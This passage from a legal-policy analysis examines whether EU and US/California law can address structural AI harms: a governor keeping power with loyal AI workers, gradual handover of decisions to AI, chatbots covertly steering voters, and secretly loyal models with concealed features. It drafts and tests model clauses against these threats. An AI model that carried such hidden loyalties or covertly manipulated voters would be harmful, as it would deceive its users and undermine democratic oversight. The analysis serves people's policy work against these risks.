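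Case A also runs into the exclusion for national security, which Article 4 TEU leaves to each member state alone. The AI Act does not apply to systems that companies supply, or governments use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The treaty probably didn't require such a broad exclusion. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court held that a government cannot take a law outside EU rules merely by citing national security, and that duties on private telecoms companies stay within EU law. In March 2026 an Advocate General, who advises the Court, concluded that EU telecoms law applied to Estonia's controls on Huawei equipment even though Estonia had adopted them for security reasons (summarised in Cole (2026), *Recent Rulings from the CJEU and the ECtHR Impacting Audiovisual Media Services*). The EU has no power over how a security service organises its own staff,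 but it might have been able to regulate the companies that supply the service with AI. Defence suppliers are a harder case because the treaties give defence policy its own procedures.

The Act's effect on national law may matter more than the duties it imposes. Its preamble says that member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act expressly allows it. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, argues that the Act deregulates more than it regulates, because it covers nearly all policy on AI systems but imposes duties on only a fraction of them. Full harmonisation of this kind is partly a response to *Tobacco Advertising*, since a law that lets every country add restrictions is harder to defend as a market law. But the Court has since accepted laws that harmonise only some aspects of a product, so Article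 114 did not require legislators to go this far.

A member state would have a few ways to fill a gap in the Act. The Act lets countries adopt rules on AI at work that are more favourable to employees. Article 114 also lets a country ask the Commission, the EU's executive, to approve a stricter national rule. If the rule is new, the country must show new scientific evidence about the environment or the workplace and a problem specific to that country. Gradual disempowerment would not qualify, because it is not an environmental or workplace problem and would affect every country.

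Countries may have more freedom over their own institutions. Italy's AI law of September 2025 reserves judicial decisions to judges and lets public bodies use AI only to support a human who remains responsible. This is close to the rule on official decisions that would block part of Case A. The Court has not ruled whether such laws comply with the AI Act. Italy could argue that it is organising its courts and ministries, while a software supplier could argue that Italy has restricted the use of a product the EU allows.

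### What happened to "society as a whole"

The AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must assess and reduce "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines much more broadly than the American frontier AI laws define catastrophic risk. It covers actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". Unlike the American definitions, it has no harm threshold, single-incident requirement or list of model conduct. The preamble mentions effects on democratic processes. The Act also presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

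The definition covers only risks that are specific to capabilities matching those of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. Case B easily meets the last condition but could fail the first, because firms could hand over many decisions to cheap, ordinary models, and the resulting harm would not be specific to advanced ones. The market condition comes from the choice of Article 114 as the legal basis. It probably excludes little in practice, since a coup in a member state would disrupt trade, though that is not the main thing wrong with a coup.

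Developers learn what the duty means in practice from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it, with comments from about 1,000 participants. Signing is voluntary, and a signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act. Developers that don't sign, such as Meta, must still meet the duty in some other way.

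The Code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- "harmful manipulation", meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The Code's examples of what to consider include risks to democratic processes, risks to economic security and risks from concentration of power. The company decides whether each of these other risks counts as systemic and deserves a full assessment. A draft from November 2024 listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks, but later drafts moved it to this second group.

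| Text | Structural harm it names | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, definition of systemic risk | Effects on society as a whole | The risk must be specific to the most advanced models |
| Code, four risks for every signatory | Manipulation of large populations | No mention of ownership, jobs or official power |
| Code, other risks to consider | Threats to democratic processes; concentration of power | Each company judges whether the risk is systemic |
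| AI Act, ban on manipulative AI | None by name | The manipulation must cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm |

The Act therefore covered structural harm, but the Code greatly weakened that coverage. The treaties did not require this, since the Act, with its wider definition, rests on Article 114, and the Code only explains how to comply with it. The more likely reason is that by 2025 evaluators had tests for whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, but no accepted test for whether it would concentrate power. The EU's AI Office, which oversees these rules, can encourage a revision of the Code without any change to the Act or the treaties.

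The Digital Services Act of 2022, another Article 114 law, imposes a similar duty. It requires online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their effects on civic discourse and elections. An American court would probably treat that as compelled opinion. Cole notes that in November 2025 the EU's General Court rejected Amazon's challenge to the validity of parts of the Act, including the rule that decides which platforms it covers. Amazon relied on its fundamental rights and did not dispute the legal basis, so the judgment only indirectly supports the duty to assess effects on elections.

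### The ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm" to a person or group. The preamble describes that harm mainly as damage to physical or psychological health or to financial interests.

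A prosecutor would find it hard to apply these words to a chatbot that covertly pushes millions of voters towards one candidate for governor. Most of the voters would lose no money and suffer no injury. The prosecutor could argue that the electorate was harmed, but would then have to explain why a changed vote is a harm, which is a political question. Covert steering also barely moved opinion in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, so it would be hard to show that any particular voter would have decided differently without it. Open persuasion that gives people accurate reasons is lawful, however effective it is.

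Article 114 does not require a harm threshold. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which rests on the same power, forbids traders to mislead consumers into purchases and requires no proof of harm. Legislators could have written the manipulation ban in the same way. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the ban covered only physical or psychological harm, and the negotiations widened it. Legislators could now add interference with voting to the list of harms, but they would have to show that the rule still served the market.

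### Hungary's challenge to the Media Freedom Act

The EU has already tried to protect democracy with an Article 114 law. The European Media Freedom Act of 2024 restricts the use of spyware against journalists, requires public broadcasters to be independent and makes media companies disclose their owners. Hungary asked the Court to annul the Act in July 2024 (*Case C-486/24*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). It argued that the Act's true aim is to promote democracy and the rule of law, that the text doesn't identify the obstacles to trade it would remove, and that differences between national rules do not justify using Article 114. It also argued that the Act interferes with national security, culture and criminal law, and that its concepts are too unclear for governments to know what they must do.

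This is essentially the argument that defeated the first tobacco directive. Liberties' *Third Party Observations to the Case C-486/24* (2026), an unofficial brief from a civil liberties group that supports the Act, answers that media freedom and the media market cannot be separated, because some foreign media companies have left countries where governments interfered, and outlets that receive state money compete unfairly with those that don't. Liberties concedes that protecting media freedom is not a core objective of Article 114, but defends it as ancillary to the market.

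The reply is convincing for some parts of the Act and less so for others. Hungary asked the Court to annul particular provisions if it would not annul the whole Act, and several of those provisions resemble rules a legislature might want for AI.

| Media Freedom Act | Connection to trade | Similar rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Media companies disclose their owners (Article 6) | Fairly strong: investors and audiences in other countries use the information | Disclosure of who owns an AI developer |
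| Countries assess how media mergers affect pluralism (Article 22) | Strong: mergers are market transactions | Assessing how AI mergers affect political power |
| Governments award state advertising by open criteria (Article 25) | Strong: favouritism distorts competition | Open criteria for government AI contracts |
| Public broadcasters have independent leadership and stable funding (Article 5) | Weaker: mostly a matter of national organisation | Independent control of a state's public chatbot |

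If the Court upheld the whole Act, drafters would therefore have a solid precedent for laws on power concentration. If it annulled only Article 5, the judgment would establish that the EU can regulate the companies and the contracts but not the organisation of public bodies.

Such a judgment may not come. In May 2026 Cole listed the case among Hungary's disputes without reporting a ruling. According to Liberties' *How Amicus Briefs Can Help EU Judges*, no other member state had adopted Hungary's position, and Hungary has since changed governments. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won two-thirds of the seats in April and promised to restore the rule of law (Wahl, *Hungary*, 2026). In November the Court closed two other Hungarian suits, over military funding for Ukraine, at Hungary's request, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ (*Суд ЕС удовлетворил запрос Венгрии об отзыве жалоб по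 финансированию ВСУ*, 2026). If Hungary drops the media case too, the legal basis will remain untested until someone else raises it. A separate judgment of May 21, 2026 concerned when one of the Act's provisions began to apply (Digital Policy Alert, *Lawsuit concerning temporal scope of Article 3 of European Media Freedom Act*).

On November 30, Grogan and Grabowska-Moroz (2026) wrote in *The (Still) Missing Chapter* that the Court had "upheld and reinforced" measures on media freedom. That could describe a ruling on the Act or a February judgment against Hungary over a radio station's licence. A drafter should check the Court's register before citing the Act as a precedent. The same paper observes that the Court has linked internal market rules to the EU's founding values, so the wider trend favours the EU.

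### Workers, wages and unanimous votes

Article 114(2) excludes tax measures and rules on "the rights and interests of employed persons", which matters a great deal for Case B. The EU could not use Article 114 to pass a law whose main object was to protect workers from replacement by AI, or to adopt the taxes on AI revenue that Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

Article 153 TFEU also lets the EU set minimum standards for working conditions. Together with the data protection power, it is the legal basis for the Platform Work Directive of 2024, which requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss someone who works through a platform such as a delivery app. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law. A similar directive for all employees would directly address one part of Case B, and countries could set stricter rules because the EU's standards would only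 be minimums.

But Article 153 excludes pay. In November 2025 the Court upheld most of an EU directive on minimum wages and annulled two provisions that intervened too directly in how countries set those wages. The EU can therefore use Article 153 to require a human to review a dismissal, but not to guarantee that workers keep their share of national income. EU tax laws normally need the agreement of every member government.

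Article 352 TFEU, the treaties' reserve power, lets the EU act when a measure is necessary to achieve one of the treaties' objectives and no other article provides the power. Since the EU's objectives include promoting its values, a law against gradual disempowerment could in principle rest on it. The Council, where the governments vote, must agree unanimously, and the European Parliament must consent. The German government may not vote yes until its own parliament has passed a law allowing it. The Court ruled in 1996 that the reserve power cannot be used to amend the treaties without following the amendment procedure. Measures based on Article 352 also may not harmonise national laws where the treaties forbid harmonisation.

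Legislators have used this power against a structural harm before. The EU's merger rules rest partly on it, because the treaty's competition articles did not clearly cover mergers. It is a poor tool against power concentration, though, because it requires unanimity, and a leader like the one in Case A could veto a law meant to stop such leaders.

### Competition law and the Digital Markets Act

The EU's competition power is among its strongest, and the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Like the Sherman Act, however, Article 102 TFEU forbids only the abuse of a dominant position, not dominance itself. Cases can also take many years. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for trying to exclude a competitor. According to Cole, the case then went through two annulments and a second, narrower decision before the General Court reduced the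 new fine to about €237 million in December 2025.

Merger control also has gaps. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and paid to license its models. The Commission considered this a merger, but the deal was too small for automatic EU review. Several countries asked the Commission to examine it but withdrew their requests after the Court ruled, in a case about a genetics company, that countries can't refer deals they have no power to review themselves. The EU could close this gap through legislation by changing the thresholds in its merger rules.

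The Digital Markets Act of 2022, which rests on Article 114, can cover even companies that became powerful without merging or abusing a dominant position. It presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion, and has for three years provided a listed service to at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Gatekeepers may not favour their own services in rankings, for example, and must let users move their data elsewhere. The Commission doesn't have to prove that a breach has caused harm. If a gatekeeper breaks the rules systematically, the Commission can order it to sell part of its business.

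American courts would also find this kind of numerical trigger easy to accept as clear. The list of services includes cloud computing, search engines and virtual assistants, but not AI models as such. A chatbot that books travel or opens other apps could count as a virtual assistant, and legislators could add models to the list. But the Digital Markets Act protects competition, so, like antitrust law, it would do little about Case B.

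### Political advertising

The EU also regulates paid political persuasion, again under Articles 114 and 16. Since October 2025, its political advertising regulation has required political advertisements to carry a label and the sponsor's name, restricted the use of personal data to target them, and barred sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote. The definition includes messages spread "by any means", so it would probably cover a chatbot that a party pays to persuade voters. It is less clear whether the regulation applies to a developer that quietly favours a candidate without payment, though a court might treat this as in-house campaigning, which the regulation also covers.

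The legal basis of the EU's political advertising regulation depends on such advertising being a service that companies sell across borders. Article 114 would not as easily support a cap on spending in national elections, because campaign finance is mainly a matter for member states, which may set such caps themselves. France limits each presidential candidate's spending, and money spent on AI canvassing counts towards the limit. Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU rather than comply with the regulation. This leaves parties with fewer lawful ways to reach voters and may push some of them towards channels that are harder to monitor.

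### Proportionality and fundamental rights

An EU law with a sound legal basis must also be proportionate, meaning suitable for its aim and no more restrictive than necessary, and must leave to member states whatever they can do well enough alone (subsidiarity). On complex economic questions, the Court asks only whether a law is manifestly inappropriate, and it has never annulled a law for breaching subsidiarity. Hungary's complaint about unclear concepts corresponds to an American vagueness claim, and the Court would review it leniently too. In 2008 the Court accepted the term "serious negligence" in a directive on pollution from ships because national legal systems already used it.

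The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is a more serious limit. The Court upheld the surveillance directive against Ireland's challenge in 2009 but struck it down in 2014 because storing everyone's communications records interfered too much with privacy. A law that made AI companies keep every political conversation so that inspectors could look for manipulation would face the same objection.

European law on free expression allows aims that the US Supreme Court rejects. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a British ban on political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight, accepting that the government could protect public debate from distortion by wealthy groups. The Charter gives freedom of expression the same meaning as the European Convention on Human Rights, which that court interprets, so an EU law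 could probably pursue the same aim. Restrictions must still be proportionate. In 1998 the human rights court found that Britain had gone too far by allowing people who weren't candidates to spend only £5 on supporting one. The Court of Justice applied a similar check in the Hungarian radio case. As Cole explains, it treated media pluralism as a right in itself and accepted competition between broadcasters as a legitimate aim, but found Hungary's rules disproportionate because the regulator had no discretion to overlook minor errors.

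European human rights law may even require governments to act. In *Bradshaw v. United Kingdom* (2025), also in Cole's survey, the European Court of Human Rights said that states must not remain passive when they have evidence of a sufficiently established and imminent threat to democracy from disinformation campaigns, but gave them wide discretion over how to respond. This duty falls on countries, and the Charter expressly creates no new powers for the EU. The right to free elections can therefore justify an EU law only if that law already has a separate legal basis.

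The EU can also sue a member state whose government behaves like the one in Case A. Wahl reports that in April 2026 the Court found for the first time that a country had breached the founding values in Article 2 TEU, in a case about a Hungarian law that restricted the portrayal of homosexuality and transgender people to minors. Only "manifest and particularly serious" breaches qualify. *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU* (2026), published by the Swedish policy institute Sieps, defends that high threshold because the EU may protect its values only within the limits of its powers. Hungary's law had also broken ordinary EU rules on services and media, so the judgment leaves some doubt whether the Court would rule against a government that breached only the values. A prime minister who used AI workers to stay in office after losing an election would be a strong test of this. But the Commission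 could bring the case only after the takeover had begun, and the Court can impose fines but has no police to remove anyone.

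## Drafting four clauses and testing them

The four clauses in this section are the author's illustrations, and no legislature has considered them in these words. Each is tested in the order a drafter would meet the limits, first for clear wording, then for conflict with free speech protections, and then for whether the legislature has the power to pass it.

### Clause 1: a ban on eroding human control

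> No person may deploy an AI system that contributes to the erosion of human control over society.

This clause fails for vagueness in an American court, whether a state or Congress passes it. A hospital that buys scheduling software couldn't tell whether it had broken the law, because the clause sets no baseline and no threshold for erosion. The word "contributes" makes this worse, since even one of a million small causes contributes. The ban also raises a First Amendment problem, because it would cover a chatbot that persuades people to trust machines more than politicians. A state would also struggle to show enough local benefit to justify the burden outside its borders.

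EU judges would be more lenient about the wording, but the clause would still need a legal basis in the EU treaties. No member state is known to be preparing a ban on "erosion", so the clause would do little to remove obstacles to trade, as Article 114 requires. The reserve power in Article 352 might support it if all 27 governments agreed.

A version that could survive covers far less:

> A lender or insurer that refuses an application or claim by automated means must, if the person asks within 60 days, have an employee with power to reverse the refusal decide the case again.

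This clause names the act, the responsible party and the deadline. A state could pass it because it regulates decisions and protects residents, although federal banking law might override it for national banks. Congress could pass the clause without that problem. Colorado's replacement AI law contains a similar right. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face significant decisions made solely by software.

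The reworded clause achieves only a small part of the original aim. Suppose an insurer handles 200,000 claims a year, its software refuses 30,000, and one in ten of those people asks for a human decision. Employees then decide 3,000 claims, or 1.5% of the total. Requiring a human decision on every refusal would raise the share to 15% and give employees ten times as many claims to decide. Either rule would slow a small part of Case B, the ten years of lawful handovers to AI. Neither would affect Case A, the takeover with loyal AI workers, because the rules cover insurers and Case A involves a governor.

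### Clause 2: a ban on secretly loyal models

> No developer may sell a model that it has secretly trained to favour the developer or a public official over the user.

The word "favour" is weak because it could cover ordinary behaviour, such as a shoe shop's chatbot recommending that shop's shoes or a commercial model refusing some requests because the developer's rules outrank the user's wishes. "Secretly" helps, since a company knows what it has concealed, but a developer could still argue that one line on page 40 of its terms was enough disclosure.

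In the United States, the bigger difficulty is that a model can favour an official just by praising them. A newspaper may support a governor without explaining why, and a developer would claim the same freedom. Courts would apply strict scrutiny if they treated the model's answers as the developer's speech, but no controlling court has decided whether they are. Congress and the states face the same problem. A state should also limit the clause to sales within its borders.

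The EU could adopt the clause as a product rule under Article 114. Its existing ban on manipulative AI covers some of the same conduct, but only where significant harm is likely. A member state would have less freedom to adopt the clause, because the AI Act restricts additional national rules.

> No one may knowingly build or supply, for a customer in this state, an AI system with a concealed feature that makes it disobey the customer's lawful instructions, disclose the customer's data or take any other action for a person the customer has not authorised. Expressing an opinion is not an action under this section.

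This wording resembles old laws against sabotage. Federal computer crime law, for example, already forbids knowingly sending a program in order to damage someone else's computer without permission. The rule depends on facts the defendant knows and on what the system did, not on the system's opinions.

The drawback is that the clause allows slanted advice, so a model that quietly told every voter that the governor was the better candidate would comply. Enforcing the clause would also require finding the hidden feature and proving who knew about it, which could be very hard if one engineer had hidden it in the training data.

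The reworded clause covers a secret loyalty in Case A, but not a governor who openly orders a loyal system, because the governor's office is the customer. If the customer is the US Army, only Congress can apply such a rule. The clause does not cover Case B, where the systems do what their buyers want.

### Clause 3: a named official and a log

> A public agency may not use AI to arrest a person, cut off a benefit or administer an election unless a named official makes the decision and the agency keeps a log.

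This clause is the easiest of the four to defend, because it binds the legislature's own agencies. The benefits part also builds on an existing duty. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it ends someone's welfare payments.

The clause has practical problems. "Administer an election" might cover the scanners that count ballots. An official could satisfy the clause by clicking "approve" every time without review, and the governor's staff could edit the log.

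> Only an official listed in a public register may order an arrest, end a benefit, cancel a voter's registration or reject a ballot, and no official may decide more than 40 such cases a day. The agency must send the legislature's auditor a record of each case, including any AI recommendation, within 24 hours. An order that breaks this section has no legal effect. When the holder of an office changes, control of its AI systems passes to the person named in a court ruling or certified election result.

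A cap of 40 cases per official in an eight-hour day allows 12 minutes for each case. A county that ends 2,000 benefits in one day would need 50 officials, so the cap would be expensive, and a legislature might reasonably choose a higher one.

Congress could apply the clause to federal agencies. It could also apply the election rules to state officials who run congressional elections, because the Constitution lets Congress override state rules for those elections. It couldn't order state police to comply, but it could make compliance a condition of some police grants. The signature is a weaker check on federal agencies, since the President can fire an agency head who refuses to sign. The log is a stronger check if it goes to Congress's own auditors.

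The EU has the least power here. A 2016 directive on police data already forbids decisions based solely on automated processing that seriously affect someone, unless a law authorises them with safeguards. EU legislators could tighten that rule, but they have no general power to decide who signs orders in a country's security service or who runs its national elections.

The reworded clause still lets machines handle intelligence work, procurement and public messaging, and a governor could fill the register with friends. But it obstructs Case A more than any other clause does. A governor who had lost an election would need people to sign each arrest order, and would lose the legal right to control the AI systems once officials certified the result. In Case B, the clause protects human decisions only in a few public agencies.

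### Clause 4: a yearly count

> Every frontier developer must report to the regulator each year the computing power it used, its customers and the number of decisions its models automated.

Developers can report their own computing power, but to count the decisions their customers automated, they would have to make estimates about other companies. A requirement to do so would probably face strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit. The clause also leaves unclear whether sorting an email is a decision, and a list of customers could reveal trade secrets.

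> (a) Each frontier developer must report its yearly training compute and the share of its revenue that comes from its five largest customers. (b) Each bank, insurer, hospital and public agency that decides more than 10,000 applications or claims a year must report how many it decided, how many of those a human reviewed, and the median review time. (c) The regulator must publish the totals and its own assessment of what they mean.

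Every company now reports only from its own records. A state could probably defend that requirement, though federal banking law might again limit what the state can ask of national banks. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, developers would argue that it displaced part (a).

Congress has an easier task, since federal agencies have long collected facts about businesses. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047, an executive order by President Biden called for developers of the largest models to report on their training, their test results and who held the model weights. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so a lasting duty would need a statute. The EU's AI Act already makes most developers of general-purpose models document their training compute. Article 114 would support requiring similar counts from banks and insurers that trade across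 borders, though its support for requiring them from public hospitals is less clear.

The clause prohibits nothing, but it is the only one of the four that would show Case B happening. Suppose two banks each receive 50,000 loan applications, and a person reviews all of them at the first bank and none at the second, so half of all applications go unreviewed. If 30,000 customers move to the second bank because it answers faster, the unreviewed share rises to 80%, although neither bank has changed its practice. No single company's report would reveal this increase. In Case A, the reports would show that a state agency's review times had dropped to a few seconds, though perhaps a year too late.

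### A structural clause that California dropped

SB 1047, a frontier AI bill, included a rule against concentrated power when the Senate Judiciary Committee considered it in April 2024. The rule required frontier developers and cloud operators to publish uniform prices, and forbade them to discriminate unlawfully in price or access. Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor, argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models, and could give better deals to businesses they owned. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* reports that the drafters removed the rule in August after startups and larger companies warned of unintended consequences, and it mentions no constitutional problem. Courts readily accept factual disclosure requirements such as a duty to publish prices.

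The bill's other response to concentration was CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster that researchers and startups could use. To illustrate the problem, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) cited a newspaper's figures showing that Meta was aiming for 350,000 specialised chips while Stanford's language-processing group had 68. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed SB 1047, had praised this part of it. Unlike the measure that would have constrained companies, CalCompute survived into SB 53, which sets up a consortium to plan it once the legislature provides the money. But the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported SB 1047, warned in 2024 that private donations to the cluster could give the largest AI companies influence over it, and SB 53 lets the University of California accept such donations.

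### How the definition shrank to a single incident

The single-incident requirement, which excludes Case B most plainly, was added late. The version of SB 1047 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in June 2024 counted cyberattack damage over "multiple related incidents". It also had a catch-all for other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity. SB 53's first definition, in March 2025, had no incident requirement. By July, according to the same committee, the harm had to arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By September 5, the wording had been narrowed to "a single incident".

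In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed "narrowing and refining various definitions" among the changes made to satisfy opponents. It didn't explain why the bill dropped the scheme and the course of conduct. At least one change broadened the bill, lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50.

The lost words would have helped only a little. A months-long campaign of AI-run extortion might have counted as a course of conduct. But a bloodless takeover would still not have met the harm threshold, and the lawful handovers of Case B involve none of the dangerous capabilities listed in the July version.

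### The veto and the question of evidence

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which might give the public a false sense of security, and that it lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He cited no constitutional limit, and even wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

Parts of the message bear on structural harm. Newsom listed threats to the democratic process and disruptions in the workforce among current risks, and said the legislature had sent him other bills on such risks. He also complained that SB 1047 ignored whether a system was involved in "critical decision-making", which is an argument for something like Clause 3. SB 53 didn't take that approach and kept the focus on developers.

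The stated reasons for the veto may not be the whole explanation. Senator Scott Wiener's office replied that the governor's criticisms contradicted one another, since he faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* attributes the veto to pressure from national Democratic leaders and industry lobbying. The group's sister organisation co-sponsored the bill, so this account comes from a disappointed supporter, though it may still be correct.

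The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom's working group published in June 2025, advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. The Assembly committee gave this as the basis for SB 53's definition, reasoning that each listed capability used to require expert knowledge. The bill's sponsors also quoted the report in a letter that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) reproduced. They cited its view that AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control have "unclear but growing evidence", and said SB 53 was meant to address these risks.

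Lack of evidence is a plausible reason for the bill to leave out gradual disempowerment, which is mostly a forecast, but a poor reason to leave out lost jobs. The September analysis listed workforce displacement among the risks that had already had real effects and loss of human control among the "less-established" ones, yet of the two, the bill covers only loss of control. That same month, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter noted a Stanford paper's finding that employment had fallen 13% among early-career workers in industries exposed to AI. Legislators may have thought that jobs belonged in labour bills, but the committee didn't say so.

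The report's own historical examples also involve diffuse harm, which the law covers poorly. The working group argued for transparency by citing tobacco companies that hid what they knew about lung cancer and energy companies that privately predicted irreversible damage. If a law with SB 53's single-incident requirement had applied to cigarettes, the tobacco companies would have had almost nothing to report.

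### Whose misuse the drafters had in mind

The marginal-risk question doesn't itself exclude Case A, because no earlier technology let a governor replace police officers who might refuse an order. But the drafters explained the danger in terms of expertise, so they pictured an amateur who gains a specialist's skills or a machine that escapes control. Case A involves neither, because the official replaces disobedient staff with software that follows orders.

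The committee's staff knew about the other danger. Their September analysis quoted a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, which warns that people in control of powerful systems may use them to "suppress dissent". The analysis called the possible effects on democracy profound. Yet the July analysis listed automating "bureaucratic functions", the first step of Case A, as a benefit of AI. It weighed that benefit against the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and weighed curing disease against the risk of designing a pandemic.

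Companies' existing practices may have influenced the list too. Senator Scott Wiener's office described SB 53 as putting developers' voluntary commitments into law, and Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would formalise what many developers already did. A law based on existing practice tends to cover the dangers that companies already test for. This explanation is an inference from the bill's history, and no drafter gave it as a reason for omitting structural harm.

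### What opponents and lawyers objected to

Industry pressure shaped SB 53. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reports that Wiener announced the July rewrite with the words "No liability". Later amendments raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, took away the attorney general's power to update who counts as a large developer, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

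By then the bill regulated no structural harms, so its opponents weren't arguing about them. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to the focus on large companies, the risk to trade secrets and the size of the penalties. Chamber of Progress called the definition of catastrophic risk vague, and considered even a model's evasion of human control "highly abstract". A proposal to add the erosion of human influence would probably have drawn a much stronger objection of the same kind.

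The constitutional objections raised in 2024 concerned the duties in SB 1047. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* called the bill "questionably constitutional" and argued that it restrained speech, in the form of code, before publication. CalChamber (2024) thought the federal government should handle the subject, which is a policy view and not a claim that the Constitution stops California from acting. The Senate Judiciary Committee found the bill's language on safety guidance "arguably overly vague" and asked for clearer terms.

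The veto message, the September committee analysis and the Senate floor analysis cite no constitutional reason for leaving out structural harm. There was a good legal reason to exclude lawful federal activity, but the committee listed that exemption only among the concessions to opponents.

California legislators do discuss such limits when they expect a lawsuit. Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025) reported that several legislators with other AI and online safety bills acknowledged in July 2025 that their measures could face tough challenges in federal court. Committees advanced the bills anyway. The legislators' openness makes it less likely that constitutional worries explain SB 53's silence, but lawyers may have given advice in private, and the choice to require only disclosure could reflect unrecorded legal caution.

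The New York and Illinois laws don't explain why structural harm is missing either.

### The gaps, by lawmaker

The verdicts below are based on the law as of early December 2026. A gap counts as chosen even if existing law covers part of it.

| Gap | Lawmaker | Limit involved | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ban on the whole drift in Case B | States, Congress | Vagueness | Forced |
| One ban on the whole drift in Case B | EU | Legal basis; Article 352 needs unanimity | Open |
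| Human review when lenders or insurers refuse people automatically | States, Congress, EU | None that bars it; federal law may displace state rules for national banks | Chosen |
| Concealed features that make a system act against its customer | States, Congress, EU | None for a rule about actions | Chosen |
| Concealed political slant in a chatbot's answers | States, Congress | First Amendment | Open |
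| Concealed political slant in a chatbot's answers | EU | None that bars a wider rule; the current ban requires significant harm | Chosen |
| Limits meant to even out AI persuasion | States, Congress | First Amendment | Forced |
| Named officials and outside logs in state agencies | States | None | Chosen |
| Named officials and outside logs in federal agencies | Congress | The President's power to fire weakens the rule but doesn't bar it | Chosen |
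| Named officials and outside logs in federal agencies | States | Federal supremacy | Forced |
| Named officials in national security services and election authorities | EU | Conferral | Forced |
| A federal AI enforcement agency independent of the President | Congress | Article II of the Constitution | Forced |
| Yearly counts from companies' own records | States, Congress, EU | Compelled disclosure in the US, probably satisfied | Chosen |
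| Developers' own published assessments of "risks to democracy" | States, Congress | Compelled disclosure | Open; probably fails in the Ninth Circuit |
| Bloodless takeovers in frontier developers' risk reports | States, Congress | Compelled disclosure of predictions | Open |
| Uniform public prices for models and computing power | States | None cited when California dropped the rule | Chosen |
| Caps on owning frontier models or AI chips | Congress | None for a broad rule on ownership | Chosen |
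| A duty on every signatory of the EU's Code of Practice to assess concentration of power | EU | None | Chosen |
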